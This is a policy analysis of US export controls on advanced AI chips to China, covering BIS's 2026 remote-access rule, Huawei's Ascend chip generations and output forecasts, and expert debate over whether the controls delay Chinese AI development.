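On November 16, 2026, while the bill was still before the Senate, the Trump administration's BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The previous week, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China.

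An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that restricted chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a "significant" volume of computing power. BIS identifies these companies by the same headquarters test as in its 2023 control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so this is roughly 758 H100s:

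12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

INF Tech's 2,300 chips would exceed the threshold even if they were no faster than H100s, and Tencent's 15,000 would be about twenty times the threshold. The threshold is much stricter than the one Heim and Egan proposed. At the utilisation they assumed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS is therefore restricting many customers who could not train a leading model quickly enough to be useful, although it also wants to limit the running of finished models, which takes fewer chips.

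The CSET and CNAS researchers had looked for a way to control the cloud service and found that BIS could do so only through the Americans involved. BIS instead controls the chip and makes the licence depend on how the chip will be used, which does not require treating computing power as an export. Wiley Rein's lawyers concluded that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. The 2023 posts had dismissed end-use controls because they apply only to goods, software and technology. That was correct for the service, but foreign providers still have to obtain the chips, and the posts did not discuss restricting them through that need.

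Whether the restrictions apply to the French company's data centre in Indonesia no longer depends on the nationality of its sales staff. A supplier that knows the company will rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers needs a licence to send it the chips. If the company decides to do so only after the chips arrive, it must apply for a licence itself. If it was already serving such customers before the rule came out, it has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews all these applications case by case.

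The French company would also need a licence for new chips, regardless of who its customers were. BIS now requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. It exempts buyers with a US headquarters or parent if the exporter files reports.

BIS also addressed the lack of customer checks that the researchers identified in 2023. Data centres, foundries and chip exporters must now investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them.

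The rule still leaves Chinese companies several ways to rent restricted chips. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. A Chinese company could apparently also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. Even a military supplier could do this without triggering the new control, although other restrictions might apply. Chips in American data centres also appear to fall outside the rule because, as Tan explained, a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would cover those chips too.

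In early criticism of the rule, Morrison Foerster's lawyers urged companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power. BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and work as a unified whole, so a provider with many sites may not know whether it is over the limit. The lawyers also called some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". Wiley Rein's lawyers wrote that US export controls had not previously barred data centres from offering this kind of remote access.

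In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new term for AI, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027.

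## Huawei's Ascend chips and whether the controls work

Chinese companies that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips can turn to Huawei, so the effect of the controls depends partly on how good Huawei's chips are and how many it can make. In *Pushing the Limits*, a data snapshot that CSET published in June 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen compared two generations of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, using technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 servers that contain them.

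### From the Ascend 910 to the 910B

TSMC manufactured the first Ascend 910, which Huawei released in 2019. On paper, its fastest version slightly outperformed Nvidia's A100, released a year later. In 2020, BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which forced TSMC to stop making the chip. Huawei turned to China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), for a second generation, the 910B, which first appeared in documents in October 2022.

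| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry, according to the 2024 study | TSMC | SMIC |
| Active AI cores | 30 to 32 | 20 to 25 |
| Vector units per core | 1 | 2 |
| Largest on-chip cache | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| Highest advertised speed, 16-bit operations per second | 320 trillion | 400 trillion |

Feldgoise and Dohmen traced the advertised rise of 80 trillion operations to three causes. Half of it, 40 trillion, came from a higher clock speed, meaning the chip completes more cycles per second. Another 20 trillion came from the second vector unit in each core. A core's matrix unit does most of the arithmetic for AI, but it has to wait if the vector unit is too slow.

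The last 20 trillion came from a change in counting. Huawei had counted only the matrix units of the 910 but counted both kinds of unit in the 910B. By the newer method, the 910 would have reached 340 trillion, so the real gain was 60 trillion, or about 18 per cent. The breakdown has no separate entry for the cores that Huawei gave up, so the figure for clock speed presumably accounts for their loss.

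Feldgoise and Dohmen checked the speed that Huawei advertised for its 910B3 chip by multiplying the operations each core performs per cycle, the number of active cores and the clock speed. With 8,704 operations, 20 cores and a clock speed of 1.8 gigahertz, the result is about 313 trillion operations a second, which matches the advertised speed. Huawei's documents listed a clock speed of 1.65 gigahertz, which would give only 287 trillion, so they concluded that the listed clock speed was an error.

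The fastest 910B has a TPP, BIS's measure of chip performance, of at least 6,400 (400 × 16), above the limit of 4,800. Huawei was therefore already selling the kind of chip the United States wanted to keep out of China.

### What the missing cores suggested

Feldgoise and Dohmen thought SMIC's limitations probably explained why the 910B had fewer active cores. Huawei may still have put 32 cores on each die but switched off 7 to 12 of them because of manufacturing defects. Or it may have designed a smaller die with fewer cores, to get more chips out of SMIC's scarce 7-nanometre capacity. They estimated that removing six cores from the original die, with no other changes, would raise the number of chips on a wafer from 120 to 131.

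They judged that Huawei was "continuing to innovate under export controls but is falling behind". Nvidia had roughly tripled the speed of its chips between the A100 and the H100, while Huawei had made its own only 1.2 times as fast. They wrote that the controls had "almost certainly" slowed Huawei, because it needed at least two years to redesign the chip and have it made in China.

The two years are weak evidence on their own, since a new AI chip usually takes several years to develop. The small improvement is stronger evidence, because Huawei had matched Nvidia on paper in 2019 and then spent those years moving its design to a worse factory.

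### The dies from TSMC

Some of the chips were not Chinese-made. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. The dies could be used in both the 910B and its successor, the 910C, which combines two dies.

Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips would have needed at most about 2.2 million dies, so TSMC's dies could in theory have covered both years' shipments with some left over. SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, but Patel and colleagues thought output would have been "much lower" without the foreign supply.

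This weakens several of the 2024 inferences. Sales of the 910B are poor evidence of what China could manufacture by itself, and the number of active cores is weaker evidence about SMIC if some of the chips came from a better foundry. The idea of a smaller die also looks doubtful. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, puts each 910C die at about 665 square millimetres, against 456 for the computing die of the original 910. If the 910B used the same die as the 910C, its die was much larger than the original 910's. Huawei may still have included fewer cores because the bigger cache takes up space, but this did not save room on the wafer.

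Feldgoise and Dohmen had also found that Huawei's documents first listed the top 910C with 50 cores and later with only 24, the same as a 910B. They suspected manufacturing problems. Whatever the cause, Huawei went on to ship the 910C in large numbers as a two-die chip.

Feldgoise and Dohmen's breakdown of the 910B's speed is still valid because it does not depend on who made the die. Their view of SMIC also has independent support from Patel and colleagues, who described its 7-nanometre yields as poor and explained that SMIC gave little capacity to Ascend dies because smaller phone processors made better business sense. Feldgoise and Dohmen had described the same competition between Huawei's phones and its AI chips.

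Epoch AI places Huawei's stockpiling of TSMC wafers in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the warning sign BIS gave foundries in October 2023 did not stop at least some of the flow. However, TSMC may have made some of those wafers before October 2023, and an intermediary may have held them for a while.

### Memory and Huawei's output in 2026

In 2024 Feldgoise and Dohmen expected SMIC to remain the main constraint on Huawei, at least in the short term. By late 2025, Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would soon have enough capacity and the shortage was now in high-bandwidth memory. BIS announced controls on this memory on December 2, 2024, but gave companies until December 31 to comply. In the meantime Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China. That was enough for roughly 860,000 Ascend 910C chips, more than all the Ascend chips Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

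They predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026, once this stock ran out. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million for that year, because Huawei designed a chip that does not need high-bandwidth memory.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
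| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The forecast was nevertheless close on how many chips Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support. Patel and colleagues had expected 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch AI's figure is 240,000.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Not all of Nvidia's chips are available to Chinese companies, so a more useful comparison for them may be with the computing power they rent, which by one estimate equals 670,000 H100s.

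Each Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's totals suggest that the older 910C is faster by BIS's measure, although Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip. If each of the 1.07 million 950s counts as half an H100, together they account for about 535,000 of the 880,000 H100 equivalents. The 430,000 910Cs must then supply the rest, or about 0.8 of an H100 each. Huawei has also gone from two dies of 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably because larger dies yield poorly at SMIC, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's new chip therefore apparently lost calculating speed when the company came to depend more heavily on SMIC, which is better evidence for the 2024 verdict than the core counts were.

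Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and it planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. Huawei has not published how fast data moves between distant parts of these systems, so it is unclear whether they work as well as their size suggests. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not finish, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

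Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Dohmen's judgement of the controls

In July 2024, a month after the Ascend study, Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan published *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*. They distinguished the controls' stated aim of slowing China's military from the unofficial aim of keeping America's economic and technological lead. They thought the controls would do little to slow the military, because most weapons use older, well-tested chips that the controls do not cover. Where the military does need advanced chips, it can use smuggled ones, earlier imports or Chinese substitutes.

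They exaggerate how easy this would be when they write that 3,500 smuggled H100s could train "a relatively advanced large language model in only 11 minutes". At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, that many chips perform about 9 × 10²⁰ operations in 11 minutes, but training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 3 × 10²³. The figure appears to come from an industry speed test that covers only a small part of GPT-3's training. Training GPT-3 in full would take these chips two to three days. That is still quick, so the argument holds for a military that wants a modest model, but not for one that wants to match the leading laboratories.

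The three authors thought the controls were more likely to achieve the second aim, but only for a while. They expected Chinese stockpiles to run out soon and the controls to "start to bite". But Chinese chipmakers that could no longer buy foreign machinery would have to buy it at home, giving domestic toolmakers the revenue to improve. They expected China to be able to make the equipment for advanced chips "before long", and urged Washington to use the time until then to develop the next generation of computing.

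Seven months later, in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Dohmen (2025), speaking only for herself, made most of the same argument but was more cautious about the outcome. She said it was "too soon to judge" whether the controls would slow Chinese AI. She now thought the stockpiles would last for the next few years, and she gave more weight to the controls on chipmaking tools, which she thought were probably working better than the chip controls, partly because Japan and the Netherlands had imposed their own tool controls.

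Later evidence supports Dohmen more on the quality of Chinese chips than on their quantity. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. But Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often followed new American controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile chipmaking tools. China could also buy an older Dutch machine capable of 7-nanometre production. Dohmen had warned that stockpiled tools would delay the controls' effect.

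DeepSeek had released R1 less than three weeks before the hearing. Dohmen told the commissioners that R1 and other leading Chinese models still relied largely on American chips, but that more efficient training might undermine the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives some reasons to doubt that efficiency will have this effect. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model that preceded R1, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. Such savings were in line with a long trend, and American companies use theirs to train better models. A country with more chips therefore keeps an advantage even when everyone becomes more efficient.

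In brief remarks on enforcement, she asked Congress to give BIS more money for enforcement and analysis. She also wanted the Commerce Department to set out what each new control should achieve and how China might respond, then check the results. Had it done so, the department might have anticipated Samsung's December shipments.

At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), a commissioner asked the witnesses to rate export controls on a scale from "absolutely critical" to "counterproductive". Dohmen placed them "somewhere between useful and important". When asked who was winning in semiconductors, she answered, "We are still ahead, but we are buying time."

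The same commissioner, Leland Miller, challenged the claim that controls would spur China's chip industry, arguing that China would pursue self-sufficiency with or without them. Dohmen agreed that the effort was decades old but replied that Chinese chipmakers had changed their behaviour. She said they had little reason to help domestic suppliers improve their tools while they could buy foreign ones, but some were now running pilot production lines for that purpose.

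There is some evidence for this. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024. CSIS reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency. But Huawei had been under separate and harsher restrictions since 2019, so its spending may not show how the 2022 rule affected the rest of the industry.

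In 2025 Dohmen and Feldgoise outlined how Chinese toolmakers were gaining market share, according to CSET, and the two commented in a Bloomberg article on China's continuing struggle with advanced lithography. Both developments fit Dohmen's 2025 position that the controls encourage Chinese suppliers but still deny them the hardest technology. That November she contributed to a CNBC article about China's use of large Huawei clusters and cheap energy. Her essay with Daniels is about open models, which chip controls can limit only indirectly, by reducing the computing power available to train them. The controls cannot stop a Chinese company from giving a finished model away.

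### The wider dispute

Many critics and defenders of the controls agree with Dohmen that they delay China without stopping it. *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, describes their benefit as a "temporary head start" at best. It cites chips that reach China through the Persian Gulf and the 7-nanometre processor that SMIC made for a Huawei phone in 2023. Neither example is strong evidence that the controls fail, because they can let some chips through and still cause a shortage. The phone processor shows that SMIC could make such chips, but the number of AI chips Huawei can sell depends on SMIC's yields and capacity.

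Patel and colleagues defend the controls by estimating what Huawei could have produced without them. They calculated that with enough memory for all the dies SMIC could produce, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000. The comparison assumes that SMIC would have given Ascend the necessary capacity, and Huawei has since found a partial way round the memory shortage. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips, many of them weaker than the 910C, is far below 5 million.

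This is good evidence of a delay, but not that the delay will last. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, July 2026) argued that the controls had slowed China but that older chipmaking equipment was helping it narrow the gap. Fedasiuk and Torres would presumably favor tighter controls on chipmaking tools, whereas Dohmen has put most emphasis on American research. The two approaches are compatible, and in 2025 she too described effective tool controls as essential to slowing Chinese AI.

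The sharper disagreement is about the military. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the chips behind advanced language models are already helping China's armed forces, directly and indirectly. It also repeats Miller's objection that Beijing will subsidise its chip industry in any case. Dohmen accepts that advanced chips have military uses and may gain more, especially in decision-making and data processing, but argues that the armed forces can meet most of their needs from a supply too small for the controls to cut off. A shortage that holds back Alibaba or DeepSeek, which need tens of thousands of chips, may hardly affect a military laboratory that needs a few thousand. If the military came to depend on the largest commercial models, a shortage at the companies that train them would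 affect it more.
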